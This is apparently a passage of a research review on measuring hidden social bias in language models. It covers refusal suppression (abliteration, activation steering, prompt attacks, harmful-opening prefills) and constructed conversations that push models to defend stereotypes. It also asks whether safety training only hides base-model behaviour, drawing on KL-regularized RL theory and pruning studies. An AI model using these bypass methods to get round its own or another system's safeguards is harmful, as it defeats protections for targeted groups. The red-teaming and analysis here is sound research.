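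Such side effects are common, according to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). Activation steering alters a model's internal processing to strengthen or weaken one behavior. In three open-weight models, steering one behavior changed about 22 to 33 of the 66 others scored, while random interventions had almost no effect. The similarity between two interventions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects, so an intervention that looks unrelated to bias may still affect it. Ong and colleagues did not ask models to choose between social groups, so their results don't show which way such choices would shift.

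In a second check, Himelstein and colleagues tested whether the unaltered model already encoded the preferences. They paired each question the model had refused with either the answer it preferred under suppression or an answer it did not prefer. The two sets of pairs produced clearly different internal states in the unaltered model, and they concluded that it did encode the preference. But the sets also contained different words, and a text that ends with one group's name will produce different internal states from a text that ends with another's, whether or not the model prefers either. The separation was largest in the first layer, where processing is still close to the words themselves, which fits the simpler explanation that the wording caused it.

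For the third check, the researchers ran the BBQ questions on Llama 3.1 8B with and without suppression. The bias scores barely changed, with race going from −1.15 to −0.48 and physical appearance from 15.51 to 15.13. However, the share of ambiguous questions that the model declined fell only from 73% to 69%, so the check covers a case in which suppression did very little. After the researchers removed the "unknown" option, the altered model declined less often and gave more extreme answers. The more extreme answers could reflect hidden bias, but they could equally reflect bias that the test introduced.

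Himelstein and colleagues also tested a prompt attack, which adds text to each question. They trained it twice on the same data and used both versions on three models. The two versions prevented refusals about equally often but produced clearly different patterns of bias. If the attack only revealed existing preferences, the patterns should have matched, so at least one version must have changed the models' preferences.

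Ten versions of the internal intervention agreed much better. Their answer sets overlapped by at least 0.75 on average, where 1 means identical sets. But this measure ignores how often a model named each group. If a model named one group nine times and another once under one version, and did the reverse under the next, the overlap would still be 1. Because all ten are versions of one method, they may also share the same error.

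The clearest evidence that removing refusals can itself change a model's answers comes from a task with no social content. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open-weight models with versions whose refusals another developer had permanently removed. The four models made a total of 21,600 predictions about whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The original models never refused, so there were no suppressed answers to release. Yet the altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Both altered models came from the same developer, so another way of removing refusals might have different side effects.

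Researchers can also detect hidden preferences without bypassing refusals, by reading the probabilities a model gives to answers it did not choose. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) did this with 13 model configurations on BBQ's ambiguous questions. One model, Jev, almost always abstained, so its ordinary bias score was close to zero. The little probability it gave to the named options still leaned towards the stereotype in all eleven categories. Five similar models showed no such hidden preference, since including their unchosen answers left the bias score the same or lowered it.

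Abstention can therefore hide a real preference, but the exact percentages obtained by suppressing refusals may still be inaccurate. A more direct check would compare a model's answers with and without suppression, using only questions it answers in both cases. Llama 3.1 8B would suit this check because it answers most of the benchmark as released. Any systematic difference between its answers would measure the effect of suppression itself.

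### How a forced choice magnifies a preference

Models taking the benchmark must name the group *most* likely to fit a description, so a slight preference can produce unanimous answers. Suppose a model gives one group a probability of 11% and each of nine others about 9.9%. With greedy decoding, the model names the first group every time, and the demographic-parity difference is 1. With sampling at temperature 1, it names that group 11% of the time, and the difference is about 0.01. A group's 90% share of the answers therefore doesn't show how strong the underlying association is.

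Removing the option to stay neutral can also produce a preference that the model would not otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. The model valued them equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint, and unequally when it had to lean one way. Himelstein and colleagues argue that neutral options hide a preference, while *Randomness, Not Representation* concludes that the format largely creates the preference.

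The disagreement is partly about whether a choice counts as bias if a model makes it only when forced to. Such a choice matters in practice if software can force it, for instance if a hiring tool accepts only a single candidate's name as an answer. It is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary conversation, where it can reply that the question has no good answer.

Question format can change which model looks most biased. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared closed questions, rating scales and open-ended questions on three small models, and the ranking of the models often reversed between formats.

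*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven kinds of task, using about 45,000 prompts, and excluded refusals from the bias score. All of GPT-5.4-mini's answers followed the stereotype when it had to allocate authority or resources between groups, compared with 57.4% when it completed sentences. This is the reverse of the paper's summary, which says that models resist stereotypes in explicit questions and repeat them in indirect ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did resist stereotypes in one explicit task, where 15.6% of its answers were stereotypical. The results are stronger evidence that task format affects measured bias than that safety training shifts bias from explicit questions to indirect ones.

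An even split is also a poor standard for the benchmark's more factual questions. Qwen2.5 14B named Vladimir Putin 97% of the time when asked which of ten politicians had the greatest aptitude for being a genocidal dictator, and cited Russia's actions in Crimea and Syria. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to tell groups apart, for example when describing the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They separate questions about facts, values and associations because each needs its own interpretation. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that treating all groups identically can lead to serious factual errors.

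The Silenced Bias Benchmark mixes questions that evidence could answer with questions that it could not. For example, lending records could show which socioeconomic class is most likely to repay a loan, but no comparable evidence supports choosing one race as the people who sleep at night.

### Scoring associations without an answer

An audit that never asks the model to comply doesn't need to suppress refusals or force a choice. In *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) removed the target's name from 1,000 hostile statements and measured how strongly the remaining words pointed each model towards different groups. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would not fill such gaps when asked directly, but the method could still score them because it uses their probabilities.

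The scores use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. Here the members are the descriptive words in a statement, and the winnings are the increase in a group's probability. For a statement with n descriptive words, the value of word j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)]

where S runs over every subset of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the group's probability when the model sees only the words in S, with placeholders for the rest. The formula averages what word j adds over every order in which the words could appear.

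Suppose a statement has two descriptive words. A group's probability is 10% with neither word, 20% with only the first, 15% with only the second and 40% with both. The first word adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 17.5 points. The second word adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to the full 30-point increase.

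The audit averages these values over the words, converts the averages for all groups into shares that sum to 1, and averages the shares over all statements. Since Shapley values sum to the total increase, the average over words is that increase divided by the number of words, or 15 points here. The final score therefore depends on how much the whole description raises a group's probability, not on how that increase is divided among the words. Measuring the increase from the probability without the description also reduces the advantage of groups that a model often names anyway.

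The statements in the main test came from 100 machine-written hateful texts, ten about each of ten groups. Jews were among the three highest-scoring groups in four of the five models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B had substantial antisemitic bias, while Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B had considerable bias against Muslims. Both biases were much stronger in Gemma 2 9B than in the older Gemma 7B. Llama 3 8B was the least biased model overall, an improvement on Llama 2 7B.

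The other 900 statements summarized stereotypes found in social media posts, and the researchers scored them against 20 groups. The five models ranked in the same order of overall bias as they did on the first set of statements, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one set of statements, although five models are too few to draw conclusions about models in general.

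A high score might also reflect a model's knowledge of which groups such statements usually attack. In a control test, the word "Holocaust" raised the score for Jews the most, which reflects historical knowledge rather than prejudice. The main test partly controls for this because each group was the original target of the same number of statements, so a model that recognized every target equally well would have spread its scores evenly. The audit still measures associations and cannot show that a model would act on them.

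### Hateful text about 1,266 groups

The 100 hateful texts came from a collection that Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues described in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023). The researchers started with short positive or negative statements about 50 religions, 193 nationalities and 1,023 ethnic groups, and repeatedly asked models to make the text more toxic. Ten models produced 1,344,391 responses. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a follow-up on attacks against people with mental illness, gives the collection's size as 459 million tokens.

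Most of the detailed results are for PaLM 2, a hosted Google model, with its adjustable safety filters at their weakest setting. Dutta and colleagues ran each starting statement at 30 combinations of temperature and top-k. Of the 75,960 runs, 93% produced at least one version that was more toxic than the starting statement. The filters blocked the first request in 23.8% of runs that started with a statement about a religion, 10.8% of those about a nationality and 5.4% of those about an ethnic group.

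The main themes in the models' output were calls for extermination or deportation, comparisons with vermin and disease, and demands to take away rights such as voting, marriage and adoption. The output associated Muslims with terrorism, Jews with greed and conspiracy, and Black people with laziness and violence. It described women as irrational and disabled people as a burden. Of 10,484 texts that mentioned the Holocaust, a language model classified 94.9% as misrepresenting it by denying it or blaming Jews for it. A manual check of 200 texts was consistent with this.

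Women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people were among the most frequent targets, although the starting statements mentioned none of them. The requests allowed the models to add targets but didn't suggest any, so the models' choices are informative. How often each target appeared is less informative, because each request built on the previous answer and a target added early could stay in the text for many steps.

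The requests asked for toxic text, so the collection does not show how often these models would produce it unprompted. The models also date from 2023. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the method even then, and it does not work on later versions of Llama and Gemma either.

### Biased claims in a constructed conversation

A model that rejects a biased claim when asked about it directly may defend the same claim if the conversation shows the model making it earlier. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) tested this by writing fictional conversations in which the model had already attributed a negative trait to a social group, then asking a follow-up question that assumed the claim was true. They paired 112 groups with negative traits from existing datasets, producing 2,841 pairs in six categories, and tested nine open-weight models and two OpenAI models.

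The researchers presented the invented conversation either as real chat history or as a single block of text. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model classified as biased, weighting the six categories equally. "Either form" means that at least one of the two presentations produced a biased answer. The last column uses Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier, instead of the main judge.

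| Model | Direct question | Chat history | Either form | Either form, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.6% | 77.1% | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 57.4% | 83.6% | 43.0% |
| Command R 35B | 17.5% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 31.4% | 49.7% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16.5% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.3% | 16.2% | 27.2% | 12.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, since the "either form" column gives a model two chances to fail. Llama 3.3 was almost four times as likely to give a biased answer with the invented history as without it. DeepSeek-V2's low score is partly misleading, because the judges often called its long, vague answers unbiased. Five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, showed no clear relationship between size and bias.

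The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. Granite's agreement with human labellers was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while people using the main judge's instructions agreed with one another at 0.54. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also wrote some of the test material. There is no sign that it scored its own answers leniently, since it gave them the highest bias score.

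National origin was consistently the worst category, while race, religion and sexual orientation generally scored lower. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that developers may monitor those three more closely. Another possible explanation is that the traits came from different sources. About 90% of the national-origin pairs came from StereoSet, while most of the gender and sexual-orientation pairs came from a collection of social media posts. StereoSet's stereotypes may be milder, which could make them harder for models to identify as harmful.

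CoBia supplies both the group and the accusation, so it measures how readily a model goes along with a biased claim, not which claims the model would make by itself. Part of the effect may come from a general tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. Researchers could separate this tendency from social bias by inventing equally harsh claims about groups with no history of prejudice against them. If models defended those claims just as often, the results would be weak evidence of social bias.

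### Whom refusals protect

Refusals can treat groups unequally. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to write stereotypes about Mexican people but wrote them about French people. Removing refusals changes the treatment of the better-protected group most, so some of the bias that appears may reflect the earlier difference in protection.

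In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-weight and two hosted models with 43,961 prompts designed to draw out hate speech. The prompts covered 16 groups, 13 in English and nine in Portuguese, with some in both. Three judge models voted on whether each of the 615,454 answers was safe, and the majority vote matched human labels 90.5% of the time. Within a single model, the share of safe answers varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on the group targeted.

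The table shows how far protection for each group was above or below the average for that language.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Black people had the most protection in both languages and disabled people the least, although the gaps were smaller in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly covers English text and groups prominent in US public debate. That would explain the pattern, but they did not examine the training data.

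The gap also tended to widen as models grew. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model gave safe answers 2% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 16% of the time. The larger model's rate was 31% for attacks on Black people and 7% for attacks on people with mental disabilities. The smaller model's gap was low because it gave so few safe answers that the rates could hardly differ between groups. Size alone did not determine the gap, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave safe answers 36% of the time, with slightly smaller differences between groups than the large Qwen model.

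The attacks on different groups were not quite identical, although Brito and colleagues describe them that way. They built each prompt from an existing hateful text about its target, so the prompts about one group may be more openly abusive than those about another, and therefore easier to refuse. They also used different source texts for the two languages. Changing only the group's name in a prompt, as in the example about Mexican and French people, avoids this problem.

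A training experiment suggests that the gaps can shrink. Brito and colleagues trained the small Llama model to prefer refusals but left all prompts about Native Americans out of the training data. The share of safe answers to those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. The study included no harmless prompts, so the model may also have begun to refuse ordinary questions about these groups.

Models also refuse negative stereotypes more often than positive ones. In fill-in-the-blank tests by Kumar and colleagues, models refused 13.6% of prompts that linked a race with a negative trait and 3.4% of those that linked one with a positive trait. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model can therefore refuse to call a low-status caste unclean but still associate a high-status caste with purity, so the positive half of the stereotype is visible even without bypassing refusals.

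### What decoding alone would show

None of these studies removed refusals by changing the sampling settings. Another form of adversarial decoding fixes the start of a model's answer. CoBia comes closest to this, because it also makes a model continue from words it did not produce. Nikeghbal and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so their results did not depend on random sampling.

Sampling alone would probably expose much less bias than suppressing refusals inside the model. Himelstein and colleagues sampled the unaltered models as many times as the altered ones, yet the unaltered Qwen 14B still gave no valid answer to 87% of the questions. Raising the temperature might add some answers. Larsen found that it made refusals less consistent, but mostly for a minority of requests, and those were for harmful content, not questions about social groups.

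The answers obtained would come mainly from questions the model refuses less consistently. Those questions may concern particular groups, so the answers would not be a representative sample. If a model consistently refused questions about religion but only sometimes refused questions about body type, its sampled answers would contain more bias about body type, even if its religious stereotypes were stronger.

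A higher temperature would also weaken the preferences in those answers, as in the earlier "he" and "she" example. The percentages found by suppressing refusals therefore cannot serve as estimates for high-temperature sampling.

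## Is the text that appears after a bypass simply the base model's?

The text that appears after a bypass is not exactly the base model's, although the two can be about equally harmful. In theory, a common form of safety training makes a base model's harmful answers much rarer without changing their content, so a bypass would bring them back intact. Real training does not meet the theory's conditions, and it appears to change both what models write and which weights their harmful answers depend on.

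### What ideal reward training does

Developers often train a model with a reward, a number that is higher for better answers. Training for reward alone can reduce a model to repeating a few high-scoring answers, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this approach. For a single request, training tries to maximise

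J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The trained model gives answer y with probability π(y), the original model gives it with probability π₀(y), and r(y) is its reward. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. The KL divergence, which earlier measured distance from an even split, here measures distance from the original model:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

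To find the best possible π, multiply each original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale the results to sum to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × ln Z. When that expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π is π*. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula differently and notes that it holds whether the reward reflects human preferences or an automatic check. Direct preference optimization aims for the same optimum without an explicit reward.

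Suppose a base model answers a request harmfully 20% of the time and refuses the other 80%, and a refusal earns 5β more reward. The formula multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−5), or 0.0067. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0017, a probability of about 0.17%. A larger reward gap would lower it further, but an exponential never reaches zero, so every answer the base model could give remains possible. In 1,000 samples from this ideally trained model, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 81%.

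### When a bypass would restore the base distribution

The formula also shows what happens to the mix of harmful answers. For any two answers y and y′,

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / β)

If the reward depended only on whether the model refuses, any two non-refusing answers would earn the same reward and the exponential would equal 1. Suppose the base model's 20% is made up of 15% detailed instructions and 5% vague ones. Training would reduce these to 0.126% and 0.042%, but detailed answers would still be three times as common as vague ones. The distribution among non-refusing answers would match the base model's exactly, and a bypass that only excluded refusals would reproduce it.

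This hypothesis holds only if all non-refusing answers earn equal rewards, which is unlikely in practice. A person comparing two harmful answers would probably prefer the vaguer one. If detailed instructions earned 2β less than vague ones, the detailed instructions' share of non-refusing answers would fall from 75% to 29%. The text that appeared after a bypass would then be less harmful than the base model's.

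The hypothesis also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Dymetman explains why it may not when the reward is yes or no. A real model cannot represent every possible distribution, and a weak penalty can favour one that concentrates on a few rewarded answers. In a toy example with three acceptable answers and two unacceptable ones, one candidate is close to the ideal distribution and gives acceptable answers 93% of the time. Another does so 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the objective ranks the second candidate higher. Some recent training methods drop the penalty, so the formula does not apply to them. Dymetman is mainly concerned with training for correct reasoning, not safety, but the same problem means that rare harmful answers are not guaranteed to keep their original proportions.

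Even under ideal conditions, excluding refusals would restore π₀, the model at the start of reward training. Developers have usually applied supervised fine-tuning by then, so π₀ is usually not the base model. The bypass can also alter the text by raising the temperature or adding a second model's preferences.

### Toxicity that returned in GPT-2

An early experiment supported the idea that training hides harmful behaviour without removing it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization to make GPT-2's continuations less toxic. They then examined its neurons, units that each add a fixed pattern to the model's internal state when active. Some of these patterns made toxic words more likely.

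Training barely changed those patterns. Instead, many small adjustments across the network shifted its internal state so that the toxic neurons activated less. Making seven of these neurons easier to activate returned toxicity to its original level.

| Version of GPT-2 | Average toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 |
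| After reactivation | 0.458 | 23.30 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The altered model's perplexity stayed at its trained level after reactivation, so the model had not simply reverted to the original. The two had equal average toxicity but may still have written different things. GPT-2 also had no refusals to bypass.

A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), makes the return of toxicity harder to interpret. The researchers repeated the preference training on GPT-2 and three newer models. They then took each model as it was before preference training, set its toxic neurons to their post-training activity levels, and changed nothing else. If the toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity fell only from 0.496 to 0.488, compared with 0.241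 after full training. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction.

The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. After training, about half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the other half pushed more, with a net reduction. Making seven neurons more active therefore probably did not reverse what training had done to GPT-2, and may have added toxicity by a different route. The experiment is good evidence that training left in place components that can produce toxic text, but weak evidence that the base model's own behaviour came back.

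### Training concentrated in the first tokens

Comparing models token by token gives stronger support for the hypothesis. In 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* ran the same harmful answers through the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and measured the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each position. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model's predictions were close to the base model's.

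The base models also usually refused when testers supplied the opening words of a refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests without those words, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with them. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing how answers begin.

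Two things weaken this comparison as a test of the hypothesis. First, the harmful answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose refusals had been defeated, and agreement between the two models' predictions on that text does not show that they would write the same answers themselves. Second, later tokens are easier to predict from the preceding text, so even unrelated models' predictions would tend to agree more as an answer goes on.

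The early-token pattern also suggests that training fell short of the theoretical optimum, because the reward formula applies from any point in an answer. If a base model that has begun a harmful answer backs out 10% of the time, ideal training with the same reward gap of 5β would multiply the odds of backing out by exp(5), or 148, and raise the probability to 94%. The safety-trained models of 2024 did much worse, with the share of harmful results rising from near zero to over half as testers supplied more of a harmful answer. This doesn't prove that training fell short, because the base model's rate of backing out may be lower than 10%. If it were 0.1%, ideal training would raise it to only 13%.

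A plausible reason for the shortfall is that reward training scores answers the model writes itself, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training has few harmful openings to correct. Supervised examples rarely include such openings either, because people do not naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training adjusts the model. Supervised training pushes up the logit of each correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.95 for the first word of a refusal if its probability is 5%, but only 0.01 for a later word already at 99%. A base model that can finish a refusal confidently therefore learns mostly from the refusal's opening.

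Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but they measured probabilities of around 0.5 for later tokens in two Llama base models. The push at that level is still 0.5, so this mechanism can explain why later tokens change less, but not why they would hardly change at all. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that early tokens also change more because they affect every later prediction, and so receive a training signal from more of the answer.

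Newer training methods can change this pattern. The staged preference training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suppressed unsafe tokens deep into an answer and made models harder to defeat with a supplied opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The difference from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. This training seems to have moved the safety-relevant change without extending it through the whole reply, although a further test found that the reply itself had also become somewhat more resistant.

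Even when a model's text looks like the base model's, its internal representations may still show signs of safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that safety-trained models represent the harmfulness of an answer more clearly as the answer grows longer. This signal is strong at the special tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn, but much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. This may explain why a model can continue a harmful answer even though it internally represents the answer as harmful.

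### Does further training bring the base model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert to their pretraining distribution when trained further, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing all its training data. Because the pretraining corpus is vastly larger than the safety data, they argue, a small amount of further training damages the compression of the safety data far more than that of the pretraining corpus.

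They tested this by training Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on smaller numbers of unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers were the safest at first but deteriorated fastest, before the decline slowed. In similar tests, the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that the examples that conflict most with the model's current predictions contribute most to triggering the reversion.

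The results are consistent with a return to behaviour learned in pretraining, but they do not establish it. Ji and colleagues measured how safe the answers were, and a model could become less safe either by recovering old behaviour or by learning new behaviour from the unsafe examples. Adversarial decoding avoids this ambiguity because it involves no further training, but the elasticity results come from further training and so provide little direct evidence about it.

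### The weights behind harmful answers

The best evidence that safety training changes more than refusals comes from removing parts of a model and observing what it can no longer do, much as neuroscientists study patients with brain injuries. Orgad and colleagues did this in 2026 by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They collected harmful answers from models whose refusals they had disabled, then scored each weight w by

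score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer, and ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes with the weight w. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w, so a negative score marks a weight that supports the harmful answer. For example, a weight of 0.02 with ∂L/∂w = −5 scores −0.1. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the answer about 10% less likely.

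The researchers removed the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The removed weights were 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply under several kinds of bypass, while most general abilities survived. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too much. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

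The reduction was smaller on unfamiliar requests. With refusals removed and a harmful opening supplied, pruning could cut Llama 3.1 8B's StrongREJECT score by 97% on requests from the collection used to find the weights, while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than ten points. On requests from HEx-PHI, under the same kind of bypass, pruning lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.35.

Weights that the researchers found using only malware requests also supported hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had removed any request that belonged to both the pruning and test categories. Different kinds of harmful answer therefore depend on some of the same weights, which would be surprising if training had only added a separate refusal for each topic.

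With a harmful opening supplied and the loss in trivia accuracy capped at five points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B but by only 47.5% in its base model. Harmful writing was harder to separate from general ability in the base model, so removing it damaged that ability too.

Published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B show roughly when this changed. With refusals removed and a loss of up to ten points allowed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 94.1% after preference training and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. In Mistral 7B, which had been trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, the reduction was 39.7%. Preference training is therefore a likely cause, but each later checkpoint had also undergone more training overall, and Orgad and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment to separate the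 two effects.

These results show that the weights are necessary for much of the harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. A model that kept only those weights would not function, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and other general abilities. Pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Further training on a small set of harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. Some of the restored answers, however, were formatted as instructions but contained nothing usable.

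Safety training appears to reorganise how a model produces harmful text, rather than leaving the base model unchanged behind a refusal. The text that appears after a bypass could still match the base model's, because two models can assign the same probabilities to their answers while computing them differently.

### How base and bypassed models compare

Few studies appear to have directly compared a base model with its safety-trained version after a bypass. Apart from the GPT-2 experiment, the clearest figures are in an appendix by Orgad and colleagues, who collected them to study pruning. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before any pruning, on a scale from 0 to 1. In every column, the testers supplied a harmful opening.

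| Model | Base | Tuned, refusals intact | Tuned, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Removing refusals brought the tuned models' scores to within 0.13 of their base models' scores, which roughly fits the hypothesis. But four of the five scored higher than their base models, so the bypass had not simply restored the base model. Instruction training may explain the higher scores, because it teaches models to give organised and specific answers, which StrongREJECT rewards. The intervention that removed refusals may also have altered the answers, as Fafuła found that removing refusals changed models' stock market predictions.

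The base models' scores are also hard to interpret because these models sometimes refused. A keyword search flagged a refusal or warning in 19% to 50% of their answers, but many of the flagged answers must still have been harmful. Olmo's base model averaged above 0.50 even though half of its answers were flagged, which would be impossible if all the flagged answers had scored zero. The hypothesis concerns only non-refusing answers, so a proper test would have to separate real refusals from harmful answers that include a warning.

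Some base models refuse requests, which also complicates the idea that a bypass returns a model to raw web text. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the Qwen base models were trained on examples of safe behaviour before their official safety training began, much as Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on instruction data.

Average harmfulness cannot show whether two models write about the same topics, use the same stereotypes or make the same mistakes. Gender bias differs between the base and tuned OLMo models, so some of the biases that researchers find by suppressing refusals may not come from pretraining.

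Open weights make a sharper test possible. Taking the logarithm of the reward formula gives

ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) = r(y)/β − ln Z

If all non-refusing answers earn the same reward, the right-hand side is the same for all of them. In the earlier example, training multiplies the probability of both detailed and vague instructions by 0.0084. A researcher could test this by sampling many non-refusing answers to one request, calculating each answer's probability under the base and tuned models, and seeing how much the ratio of the two varies. Repeating this at each published stage of Olmo 3's training would show which stage changed the answers and which only made them rarer.

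The text is unlikely to match the base model's exactly, because a model can stay very close to its base at each token and still produce a noticeably different mix of complete answers. If one kind of answer gained 0.01 per token in log probability relative to another, the difference would reach 3 over 300 tokens, and the ratio of the first kind to the second would be about 20 times what it was in the base model.

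## Can the outputs be traced to the pretraining data?

Researchers can trace many of a base model's stereotypes to its pretraining data, but usually to patterns across a huge number of documents rather than to particular texts. Word-for-word copying is a more direct link, but models rarely copy most text this way. Later training also changes what models write about social groups, sometimes in ways that the published training data does not obviously explain.

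### Why the question needs public training data

Most developers of open-weight models keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders can show that Llama 3.1 8B associates Muslims with terrorism but cannot count how often its training text did the same. Much of the research on the origins of such outputs uses two model families whose pretraining data was released publicly, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The first OLMo models were trained on Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, and Pythia was trained on an older corpus, the Pile.

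Both families also include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. These show when a bias appeared, and so which stage of training could have caused it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) focused on Pythia because its checkpoints and data are available and other researchers had already searched the data exhaustively for repeated and memorised passages.

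A corpus this large contains sentences that support almost any association, so finding one that matches an output proves little. It is more informative to compare many associations and see whether those stronger in the text are also stronger in the model.

### Women and men at work in Dolma

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler and colleagues made this comparison for gender and 220 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as its name. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share of these mentions was also below their share of the US workforce, so the corpus itself under-represented women.

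The researchers then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about each occupation: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and an Instruct version that had also had preference training. They used 23 prompts and four decoding settings and drew 50 answers for each combination, which produced over 3 million texts. A text counted as female only if all its gendered words were female, and likewise for male. They measured the change from the corpus as

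average shift = (1/n) Σₒ (Mₒ − Dₒ)

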